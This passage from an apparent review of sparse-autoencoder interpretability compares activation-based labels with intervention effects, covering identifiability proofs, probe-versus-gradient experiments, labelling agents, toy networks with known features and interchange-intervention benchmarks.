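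The output test favors two of the three methods. Labels from clamping are based on the same intervention that the test repeats on new prompts. In the last layers, steering with a feature is almost certain to make its projected tokens more likely. Labels from activating passages have neither advantage, so they score lower partly because of the choice of test. The test also does little to distinguish similar labels, because the alternatives come from random features.

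Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two labels, one from activating passages and one from projection, for each of 100 Gemma-2 features that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the projected tokens expressed a more general version of the activating concept, and for another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation. One of these features fired on mentions of notable places, organisations and events, while its projected tokens concerned self-reflection and purpose.

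Output evidence can also help to predict activations. Some features never fire on the corpus that Neuronpedia uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these "dead" features and wrote about 1,600 prompts for each, based on the tokens that projection and clamping had linked to it. Of the residual-stream features, 62% fired on at least one of their prompts, as did 9.1% of the MLP features. In most successful cases, the beginning-of-text marker followed by one of the linked tokens was enough. With so many attempts per feature, one activation is weak support for a label, but it shows that a feature can seem dead only because the corpus lacks the right text.

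### What a record of activations leaves open

These experiments show that labels from activations often fail to predict effects, but a better labeller might do better. Guo and colleagues prove that there is a limit no labeller can overcome by using activations and outputs alone. Write H for the model's internal state at all token positions after the first, and F(H) for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the state. For a small edit, the output changes by approximately the dot product of the edit with the gradient ∇F(H), which lists how strongly F responds to each coordinate. Averaged over prompts, this is

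α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution. Someone who only observes the model on ordinary prompts has to infer α from pairs of H and F(H).

Suppose one prompt has state (0, 0) and output 0, and another has state (1, 0) and output 1. The function F(x) = x₁ + t x₂ fits both observations for any number t, because x₂ is zero in both. Steering by 1 along the second coordinate changes the output by t, so the same observations are consistent with an effect of 100, −100 or zero.

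The general proof works the same way. Let V contain every direction that can be built from differences between observed states. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and an observed state x₀, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀)

The added term is zero at every observed state, so F and F_ζ produce identical records. But the average effect of the intervention differs between them by the dot product of ζ with the average edit. If the average edit has any part outside V, a suitable ζ can give the effect any size and either sign. Correlations, significance tests, differences between group averages and fitted lines then can't determine the effect, because they are the same for F and F_ζ. Neither can a list of max-activating passages, which depends only on the states.

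The result depends on which functions count as possible. A limit on how steep F can be would narrow the range of possible effects, but requiring F to be smooth would not, because the added term is linear. Anyone with the model's weights can still compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt, so the proof doesn't imply that effects are unknowable.

Guo and colleagues compared each prompt only with others that had the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions. In every model they tested, the median steering vector had more than 99.9% of its length outside V. This figure reflects the size of the groups more than the features, because almost any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions lies mostly outside a given ten-dimensional subspace. A much larger and more varied set of prompts might cover the directions that V misses.

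### A probe that predicts 1 when the effect is 0

Activation evidence can mislead about the effect of an intervention even in a very simple case. Let the state have two coordinates that are always equal, H = (X, X), and let the output depend only on the second, so that F(x) = x₂. The coordinates could represent two features that always fire together, of which later layers use only one. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe, here a straight line that predicts the output from the first coordinate. The probe's slope is 1, because the first coordinate and the output are always equal. If the researcher then steers by adding 1 to the first coordinate alone, the output does not change.

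| State | Output if F = x₂ | Output if F = x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), observed | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2), observed | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0), after steering from (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 2), after steering from (2, 2) | 2 | 3 |

The probe predicts an effect of 1, but the true effect is 0. If the output had depended on the first coordinate instead, the observations would have been the same and the prediction would have been right.

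More data would not necessarily correct the mistake. If the second coordinate differed from the first by a little random noise, the observations would cover both directions, and a regression on both coordinates could recover the true effect. But a probe on the first coordinate alone would still have a slope close to 1. Researchers who test features one at a time have the same problem whenever related features fire together.

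Guo and colleagues show that the gap between a probe's prediction and α always splits into three parts. One part, which they call the omitted-variable term, is the error in this example. It arises because the probe's slope includes the influence of everything that varies with the feature, while the edit changes the activation only along the feature's direction.

Another part, the Stein residual, measures how the slope across prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. If H is either −1 or 1 and F(x) = x³, the line through the two observations has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points.

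The remaining part arises in ablation, which makes a larger edit on prompts where the feature fires more strongly. If the output is also more sensitive to the feature on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong average effect. Fixed-size steering avoids this problem because the edit is the same on every prompt.

### The gap in four language models

Guo and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each feature's activation helps predict the log-probability of the correct answer, accounting for features that fire together. For each selected feature, they fitted a probe that predicted this log-probability from the projection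 of the final token's state onto the feature's decoder vector.

The second column of the table compares the size of α for steering with the size of the effect the probe implies. The other columns are for ablating one feature at a time, and show how often each method predicted the right sign and how well its predictions correlated with the measured effects within a task.

| Model | α relative to the probe's slope, median | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
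|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

A typical probe therefore overstates the effect of steering by a factor of roughly 20 to 35. Noise in the fitted slopes doesn't explain this. Guo and colleagues simulated what the median ratio would be if the true slope equalled α and the fitted slope differed from it only through sampling error. For each model, all 20,000 simulations gave a higher median ratio than the observed one.

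The probe predicted the correct sign 17% to 35% of the time, but this range can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. The probe used only the final token, where many of the features never fired. It predicted that ablating those features would change nothing, and Guo and colleagues counted every such prediction as a wrong sign.

Probes based on an average over all positions largely removed this blind spot. They still disagreed with the sign of α in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average, and the rate was close to 50% in both Gemma models. Probes that used the final token did better at predicting the direction of steering at that token. When the steering strength equaled the feature's maximum activation, their sign matched the measured effect for 65% to 83% of the selected features, compared with 95% to 98% for the gradient.

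Activation evidence was also a poor way to find the most influential feature. Guo and colleagues tested how often each method gave the top rank to the feature with the largest response to steering, across 28 combinations of model and task. For steps of one standard deviation, the gradient was right in all 28, FDFI in four and the size of the probe's slope in two. Random choice would be right in about three. But FDFI had already selected the candidates, so this doesn't show that it is no better than chance at picking features from the whole dictionary.

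They then used each method to choose sets of up to ten features and ablated the sets on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation or by probe slope in all 28 combinations. They also changed it more than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero. A large effect isn't necessarily the desired one. A feature can rank high because removing it disrupts the answer for reasons unrelated to its label.

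### Where the gradient stops working

The gradient describes the response to a very small push. In the main steering test, the push was a quarter of a standard deviation and typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of one percent. The gradient predicted the correct sign for all 380 measured effects, and the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was almost exactly 1. For pushes this small, the agreement mainly confirms that the researchers computed the gradient correctly, because a gradient is by definition the ratio of effect to push size as the push shrinks toward zero.

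Larger displacements are a better test of the gradient's predictions. When Guo and colleagues added a displacement equal to the feature's maximum activation, the measured effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half for only 4% to 24% of the features that FDFI had selected, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it differed by that much for 65% to 74% of them, and the gradient ranked the most influential feature first in only five of the 28 combinations, little better than random choice. Templeton and colleagues clamped the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to ten times its maximum, so gradients measured on ordinary text would not reliably predict the results of that kind of demonstration.

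In the "Turkish" example from the section on ablation, the method both works and fails on the same task. The gradient predicted that removing the feature FDFI ranked first would have little effect, a change of 0.012 standard deviations of log-probability, and the measured change was 0.015. It predicted that removing the feature FDFI ranked 23rd would make "Turkish" more likely, with a change of 0.224, and the measured change was 0.201.

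For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the researchers removed ten features at once, which they had selected partly using the gradient. They also used the gradient to predict that this would make "Italian" more likely by 0.316 standard deviations, but it became less likely by 0.066. Predictions for single features on the same prompt were still accurate, so adding up accurate predictions doesn't always give the effect of removing a group.

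The gradient can be less accurate than a probe even for one feature. In one of the paper's toy examples, H is 0 or 2 with equal probability, F(x) = x²/4, and the intervention sets H to zero. The probe's slope is ½ and the average edit is −1, so it predicts an average change of −½. The gradient at 2 is 1 and the edit there is −2, so the gradient predicts a change of −2 on that prompt and 0 on the other, which average to α = −1. Setting H to zero changes the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and leaves it unchanged on the other, so the actual average change is −½, as the probe predicted. The gradient overstates the effect by a factor of two because the curve flattens as H approaches zero.

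Guo and colleagues target the first-order effect of a specified intervention. They consider it a broader question whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. They still recommend using activation statistics to find candidate features, as long as claims about an intervention's effect rest on evidence about that intervention.

### Separate descriptions for the two ends of a feature

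One label may not be enough to describe a feature if its effects can differ from what its activations suggest. In September 2026, *From Input to Output* introduced DAFI, an agent that writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, if a feature fired on "cat" and "kitten" and promoted "cute" and "lovely", the third description would be that it turns text about cats towards affectionate language.

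Each description has its own test. For the input description, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. The description passes if at least 80% of each group behave as predicted.

To score the output description, DAFI amplifies the feature in text where it already fires and records which tokens' logits rise and fall most. The score is the share of the total rise that fits the description, minus a penalty for falling tokens that also fit it, and the pass mark is 0.5. For example, if "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 1.2, the description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. "Adjectives for animals" covers the same 5 points but also includes "fierce", so it loses 1.2/6 and scores 0.63.

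A language model reads the evidence from both ends and rates the connecting description from 1 to 5, where 4 or higher is a pass. If any description fails, the agent has up to ten rounds to revise it, try different contexts or change the strength of the intervention.

The main experiment used 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. At first, 8% passed all three tests, and 80% did after revision. On a subset of 100 features, DAFI's output descriptions scored 66.7% on average, compared with 27.8% for the clamping method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Its input descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, the agent that tests labels on new text and revises them.

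These gains arise partly because DAFI repeatedly revises its descriptions using the scores on which it is evaluated. It also writes the output description from the same kind of token changes used to score it, so the output score measures how well the description summarises the tokens, not how well it independently predicts them. The clamping method had one attempt and used random text instead of text that activates the feature, which may have put it at a further disadvantage. The pass rate also depends on the thresholds. It falls from 80% to 49.6% when the pass mark for inputs rises from 80% to 90%, and to 16.4% when the connection must score a perfect 5.

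For 215 features, the input and output descriptions both passed. The researchers sorted these pairs of descriptions into three kinds with help from a language model.

| Relation between input and output | Share of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Fires on construction materials, promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different concepts with a connection | 63.7% | Fires on tourism, promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" |
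| No established connection | 7.0% | Fires on "progress", promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

For about 71% of these features, a label that correctly described the input would not name what the feature promotes. The share with a real connection is harder to judge, because a language model can find some link between almost any two topics. Two of the researchers rated 40 features without seeing the automatic scores, and they agreed with the first model's decisions on whether the connection passed 95% and 92.5% of the time. A second language model agreed with 80.4% of the decisions across all 250 features. These checks show that different judges find the same links plausible. To measure how often a plausible link appears by chance, one could pair the input description of one feature with the output description of another and have the same judges rate those pairs.

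*From Input to Output* also tested whether DAFI's descriptions help in choosing features for steering. A language model used the descriptions and scores to predict which of 500 concept-feature pairs from AxBench, all from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, would steer well. The test compared average steering scores as each method kept progressively fewer features. Overall, DAFI's choices did 23.2% better than no selection and 30.5% better than the output score of Arad and colleagues. The output score therefore did about 6% worse than no selection, although it had improved steering in the original study. The two results don't contradict each other, because the original study used a larger model, a different judge and a different way of choosing the steering strength, but they suggest that a score that identifies good steering features in one setting may not do so in another.

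## Tests where the right features are known in advance

When activations and interventions suggest different labels for a feature in a language model, researchers usually don't know which label is right. They can check only where they already know the answer. To do this, they can build a small network or artificial data around concepts they have chosen, or use a task for which earlier work has identified the variables that a real model represents. In this section, "true features" are the known concepts, and "SAE features" are the units an SAE has learned.

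### A toy network with 32 true features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a network that squeezes 32 numbers into 8 and then tries to recover them:

h = W x

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the 32 inputs is a true feature. It is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of W (W_i) is the direction of true feature i in the eight-dimensional state h. During training, errors on each true feature counted 10% less than errors on the one before. The trained network stored the 22 most important true features but not the other ten.

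Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on h. A good one kept the four strongest activations, and a deliberately degraded one kept 13. For each of the 22 stored true features, Bal found the SAE feature whose decoder vector had the highest absolute cosine similarity with W_i. Bal counted the true feature as recovered if this similarity was at least 0.90.

To test a match by ablation, Bal presented one true feature alone, set the matched SAE feature to zero and computed

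specificity = drop in the output for true feature i / average absolute change in the other outputs

To test a match by steering, Bal forced the SAE feature on while the true feature was absent, and compared the rise in the true feature's output with the changes in the other outputs. A specificity of 1 means the target output changed no more than the others. Bal called a match causally inert if the SAE feature never fired when its true feature was present. An ablation specificity of zero alone can't show this, because the SAE feature could also have fired but had no effect.

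### Two true features on one line

The good SAE had two inert matches, and each arose because the network stored two true features in opposite directions. In one match, W_1 and W_8 had a cosine of −0.9998. Storing features this way saves space and does little harm, because the two cancel only when both are active, which happens on just 0.25% of inputs.

Suppose the network represents true feature A as a unit vector d and true feature B as −d. An SAE feature has d as both its encoder and decoder vector, and all biases are zero. The table applies the clamping formula, x′ = x + (c − z) d, to this case.

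| Input and intervention | SAE activation | State | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.6, no intervention | 0.6 | 0.6 d | 0.6 | 0 |
| A at 0.6, remove the SAE feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B at 0.6, no intervention | 0 | −0.6 d | 0 | 0.6 |
| B at 0.6, remove the SAE feature | 0 | −0.6 d | 0 | 0.6 |
| Neither, set the activation to −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 d | 0 | 0.6 |

When B is present, the encoder computes a raw value of −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero. Ablation then subtracts zero times the decoder vector d, which leaves the output unchanged. But d still lies along B's line, so pushing the state backwards along d produces B. The push would also lower the output for A, but the network's final ReLU already holds that output at zero, which helps explain why steering looks so specific.

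In Bal's good SAE, feature 78 fired on every sample of true feature 1 and on no sample of true feature 8. Ablating it affected the output for true feature 1 with a specificity of 535. Forcing it to a negative value raised the output for true feature 8 with a specificity of 310. The two SAEs contained five such pairs of true features. For the true feature in each pair that didn't activate the SAE feature, ablation had exactly zero effect, while steering had a specificity between 143 and 310.

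Bal describes these true features as "unmonitorable yet steerable" through the same SAE feature. The steering result is an extreme case of sufficiency under forcing, because the encoder never produces a negative activation. The audit shows that the true features are unmonitorable through the matched SAE feature, but not through the SAE as a whole, because Bal tested only the closest match among 128 features.

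Another SAE feature probably responds to true feature 8. An SAE with non-negative activations can't produce −d from a decoder vector of d, so it needs other features to reconstruct that state. If W_8 has a length of about 1, leaving true feature 8 out of the reconstruction would add about 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017 to the average squared error. Leaving out both inert true features would add 0.033, three times the total error that Bal reports for SAEs of this kind. An SAE feature may well point along −d with a cosine of, say, 0.999, but the matching ignored signs and so chose feature 78, which scored 0.9997.

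SAEs for real models do learn such pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Many came in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors, so each end of the line had its own feature. To find these pairs, they multiplied the cosine between two encoder vectors by the cosine between the matching decoder vectors, which gives almost 1 when both cosines are close to −1. Most features that fired on over 30% of tokens had a partner with which this product was above 0.9. Ablation can detect the use of either end of such a pair, provided the experimenter removes the feature for that end.

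Another remedy is to let activations be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both directions along a line. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does something similar with a separate threshold for each sign. In the table's example, the activation would be −0.6 when B is present, and ablation would remove B. Signed activations suit concepts that are opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment. If A and B are unrelated, the feature needs two labels, one for each sign.

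### What the 77% figure counts

The results in the body of the paper don't support the abstract's claim that up to 77% of features that pass the 0.90 threshold in a degraded SAE are causally inert.

| Run and SAE | True features recovered | Matches that never fired |
|---|---|---|
| First run, good | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| First run, degraded | 11% on average over three seeds | 17 of 22, only one of them above the bar |
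| Rerun, good | 22 of 22 | 2 of the 22 recovered |
| Rerun, degraded | 18 of 22 | 3 of the 18 recovered |

The 77% is 17 of 22 matches. Bal matched every true feature to its nearest SAE feature, however distant, and 16 of these 17 matches fell below the similarity bar. Those 16 SAE features point in other directions, so their failure to fire is to be expected. Among recovered features, the rate in the rerun was 17% for the degraded SAE and 9% for the good one. On a Windows computer, the degraded SAE's count was 4 of 19, because one match was close to both the similarity bar and the cut-off for firing.

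Bal reran the experiment with settings that make training exactly repeatable, and attributes the new counts to the training runs ending at different weights. Different weights could easily explain a change of one or two features. But recovery in the degraded SAE rose from about 11% to 82%, and the standard deviation across the original seeds was only 6 percentage points, so something else may have changed as well.

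In both runs, some SAE features had decoder directions that matched a true feature almost perfectly but never fired for it. All five inert matches in the rerun had cosines of at least 0.986. The rates are much less certain, since the audit is one researcher's work and the rerun used one seed per SAE.

Bal also applied the audit to a public SAE for one layer of GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small has no known true features to compare with, so Bal wrote eight prompts about each of 83 concepts and eight without it, then used the difference between the average states on the two sets as the concept's direction. With the match threshold lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matches was inert (14%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 58%). Bal tested only the last token of each prompt, so the test could have missed features that fire on earlier tokens.

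The matches between features and concepts were often doubtful. A single SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. The SAE may have too few features to separate these subjects, or the estimated directions may share something unrelated to the subjects. Bal does not settle which explanation is correct.

### A task with known variables

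In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) took their known features from a real model, GPT-2 Small. They used indirect-object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct completion is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

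Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Three variables describe each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues used them to build a dictionary by hand. The vector for each value of a variable is the average activation on prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

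u(Mary) = average activation when the indirect object is Mary − overall average

They then approximated each activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each variable. They used this supervised dictionary as a standard for judging SAEs on approximation, control and interpretability.

**Approximation.** The sufficiency test replaces the activations a in a group of attention heads with their reconstructions â. The readout is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, which averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model. The necessity test removes the reconstruction and keeps everything else, so the activation becomes the average reconstruction plus a − â. If the reconstruction contains everything the task needs, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with its average:

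necessity score = 1 − |D_mean − D_removed| / |D_mean − D_clean|

Here D is the logit difference, measured after mean ablation, after removing the reconstruction, and without intervention. If these three values are 0.3, 0.9 and 3.3, the score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8.

The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did significantly worse, and SAEs trained on general web text did even worse. Both tests measure a dictionary as a whole, so they don't support a claim that any one feature is necessary or sufficient. A dictionary of meaningless features that reconstructed every activation exactly would score perfectly on both.

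To test control, one changes "Mary" to another name by subtracting the supervised dictionary's vector for Mary and adding its vector for the new name. The model should then behave as it does when given the activations from a prompt that really contains the new name. It predicted the same token in over 80% of cases.

A search chose which SAE features to remove and add on each prompt, regardless of their labels. In SAEs trained on the task, two to six changes could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more changes, and did about as well as a control SAE trained on the task with random, frozen decoder vectors.

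Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly. Later SAEs that were trained on the task and better tuned came close to the supervised dictionary when used to edit the indirect object and the order of the names, so the original gap was partly due to training choices.

The researchers automatically labelled SAE features with combinations of the three variables, such as "the indirect object is one of these ten names and comes first", and scored each label by F1. Many features had good labels, even in SAEs trained on web text. In the SAEs trained on the task, keeping only features whose labels scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those features destroyed much of it.

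Even with good labels, the SAEs trained on web text were not easy to control, because edits guided by the labels still had to change many features. Activation evidence on this task can look convincing before anyone edits a feature. In a more recent SAE, described in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), at least one feature for each of 16 names had an average activation of 30 to 52 when the name was the indirect object and 0 to 7 when it was the subject.

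### Occlusion and over-splitting

Knowing the variables also let Makelov and colleagues see what the SAEs missed. One attention head in layer 10 uses both the subject's name and the indirect object's, and ablating the information about either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs trained on this head's activations had features for many individual indirect objects but for few subjects. The researchers call this feature occlusion, and it held across a wide range of SAE sizes and sparsity penalties.

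They suspected that length was the cause, because the supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. As they subtracted a larger share of the indirect object vectors from the activations, the SAEs learned features for more subjects.

A simplified calculation suggests why a small difference in length could matter. Suppose an SAE's total loss includes a penalty of λ per unit of activation. Representing a component of length r then lowers that loss by at most (r − λ/2)², and does not lower it if r is below λ/2. With λ = 1, the maximum reduction is 0.01 for a component of length 0.6 and 0.09 for one of length 0.8, so a component a third longer gives a maximum reduction nine times as large.

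Because of occlusion, ablating every labelled feature of this head while keeping the SAE error term could leave much of the information about the subject in place.

The SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the two names, which has only two values but was split into ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small set of prompts with the same name order. The sets barely overlapped, and nothing obvious distinguished them. SAEs with different random seeds or training prompts learned features that were more alike than chance would predict, so the over-splitting was not just noise.

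Training can even favour an SAE with the wrong features. Makelov and colleagues created artificial data with two round clusters, for which the ideal SAE would have two features. For every strength of the sparsity penalty, they found an SAE with many random features that had a lower total loss than the ideal one, even in the limit of infinite data.

Over-splitting makes a correct concept look wrong in several tests. If ten features each cover a different tenth of the prompts with one order, each has a recall of 10% for that order, so its F1 is only 0.18 even with perfect precision. Ablating one of them affects only a tenth of those prompts, so the average effect is small even though no other feature duplicates it. Testing all ten together would avoid both problems, but the experimenter would first have to know which features to group.

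### Later tests with known answers

Building the supervised dictionary required a detailed account of how the model does the task. In 2024, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues proposed *SAGE* (unrelated to the labelling agent of the same name described earlier), a framework that finds the relevant places in a model automatically, and applied it to Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares SAE features with directions that a supervised method learns for each known variable. It copies a feature's value from one prompt into another and checks whether the output changes as it should if the feature represents the variable. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* notes that many studies have found that SAE features do worse than supervised methods on tasks with known variables.

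*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the indirect-object task. It selects features on one set of prompts and tests edits on another set with different words and sentence patterns. This is stricter than the test by Makelov and colleagues, who let the search choose new features for every prompt.

Artificial data have also become more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, placed 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". They trained SAEs with 4,096 features and scored each one as a detector of the true feature it matched best. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes. The SAEs with the best reconstruction were poor detectors. Every true feature in these data is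 a direction by construction, so the failures can't be due to features that aren't directions.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same data to test SAE benchmarks. One of them, spurious correlation removal, is based on the biography experiment by Marks and colleagues. It ablates the SAE features most associated with an unwanted attribute and scores the SAE by how much of a classifier's bias disappears. With ten features ablated, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 ablated, SAEs whose decoder vectors matched the true directions more closely tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

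One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary puts the unwanted attribute in a single feature, so nine of the ten removed features encode something else. A second ablation score, which checks whether removing features harms one classifier more than related ones, had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality at ten features. A measure based only on activations did better. It trains a small classifier on a few SAE features, and its correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the SAEs could be expected to cover. These results show that a score isn't valid just because it measures a causal effect. They concern scores for whole SAEs and don't undermine the original biography experiment, in which people chose the features by reading them.

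### From known answers to large models

The ways interpretations fail in these tests carry over to large models better than the failure rates do. In the toy network, a decoder vector can match a concept almost perfectly while the feature never fires for it. In the indirect-object task, a real model can use a variable that its SAE hardly represents. Neither result indicates how often such failures happen in a large model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many true features a language model has, how correlated they are, or what other structure the artificial data leave out. They therefore treat failure on such data as a warning, but not success as proof that an SAE will work on a real model.

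Remedies tested on artificial data may not transfer to real models either. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), allowing negative activations made reconstruction worse on the activations of Pythia-160M and an image model, DINOv2, but had a different effect on artificial data.

Real features can also lack the fixed meaning that toy tests assume, in which case no single true feature could serve as the right answer. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with opposite pairs whose two ends seemed to follow topics that changed from text to text, such as facts about a casino and the search for a buyer. A judge compared the results with examples that had activated each end. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

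In larger models, too, researchers can find a feature without being able to confirm its effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of translation in Gemma 2 and 3, found 22 features that passed a strict criterion for discovery, but only one had robust causal effects across languages. Without knowing the right features in advance, we can't tell whether the other 21 had the wrong labels, shared their function with other features, or had no role in translation.

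## Evidence that the model itself represents the concept

People who label a feature "deception" usually mean that the model uses it to keep track of deception. This is a stronger claim than that the feature activates on lies or can make the model write them. Nobody has a list of the variables a large model uses to track deception, so the claim needs tests that would fail if the model tracked it in some other way.

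### A feature that passes both tests but tracks something else

Suppose a model's state has two coordinates. The first, s, measures how much the text sounds like a thriller. The second, t, is 1 when a speaker knows that their statement is false. Later layers use only t to answer the question "Is the speaker lying?" When the model writes freely, any s above 5 makes it write thriller scenes, which contain many lies. An SAE feature reads s and writes along s.

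| Text and intervention | s | t | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie in a thriller | 1 | 1 | Answers "yes, lying" |
| Lie in a business letter | 0 | 1 | Answers "yes, lying" |
| Recipe, feature clamped to 10 | 10 | 0 | Writes a scene full of lies |
| Lie in a thriller, activation copied from an honest letter | 0 | 1 | Still answers "yes, lying" |

Max-activating examples and clamping can both seem to support the label "deception" for a feature that the model doesn't use to recognise lies. If the feature responds to thrillers, and most lies in the corpus occur in thrillers, its top passages will contain lies and clamping it will also produce lies.

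*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together in the data, an SAE can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every thriller passage contained a lie and no other text did, s and t would always be equal, and a single feature pointing along (1, 1) would reconstruct both. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, so the researcher would need thriller passages without lies and letters that contain them.

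### Interchange interventions

The last row of the table is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on a source text, records the feature's activation, and gives the feature that activation while the model processes a different text, the base:

x′ = x + (z_source − z_i) d_i

This is the clamping formula with c set to a value the model produced. It avoids forcing a feature to ten times its maximum, but a natural activation can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the model's state on the base text.

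The test also allows a more specific prediction than clamping. If the feature encodes one attribute, copying its activation should change the model's answer about that attribute to the source's answer and leave its other answers unchanged. In the toy example, the answer about lying should have changed to "no" but did not, so the result counts against the label.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark on this idea. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For example, if a set of features encodes a city's continent, copying their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". It should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark combines two rates:

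score = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Cause is how often the targeted attribute changes to the source's value, and Isolation is how often the other attributes keep their original values. The researchers tested several methods, including a 16,384-feature SAE, on Llama 2 7B.

| What the experimenter copies | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state at the entity's last token | 40.5% | 39.5% |
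| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions trained to change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions also trained to preserve the rest | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that changed nothing would have a Cause of about 0 and an Isolation of 1, for a score of about 50%, so the SAE features scored slightly worse than no intervention. Huang and colleagues had chosen the features with a classifier that predicted the attribute from their activations, but how well a feature correlates with an attribute is a poor guide to the effect of changing it. Their procedure also replaced the state with the SAE's reconstruction, so any reconstruction error could have damaged the other answers.

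Some failures may be due to the model rather than the method. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. If the model doesn't store two attributes separately, no feature can pass the test for only one of them.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, adapted the benchmark by training a mask to select which SAE features to copy. The mask selects features for their effects, which makes this a fairer test of whether the dictionary contains useful ones. But it doesn't test a feature's label, because the mask can select any combination that works, even the thousands of features that Hoang and Chatterjee obtained for a city's country. To test a label, a researcher would have to choose the feature by its label before copying its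 activation.

Karvonen and colleagues also argue that zero ablation is a stronger test than steering of whether a small group of features contains a whole concept. Steering a few important features may change behaviour even if many others share the concept, whereas ablation removes the concept's influence only if the experimenter has found all the features that represent it.

### Good labels for untrained models

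A randomly initialised transformer has learned nothing. If its features get labels as good as a trained model's, good labels don't show that a model has learned to represent the concepts they name.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the original models and on three kinds of randomised model:

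- models with the weights they had before any training
- trained models with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the original embedding and unembedding weights left in place

A fourth comparison kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token its own random starting vector. For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and scored the labels by fuzzing.

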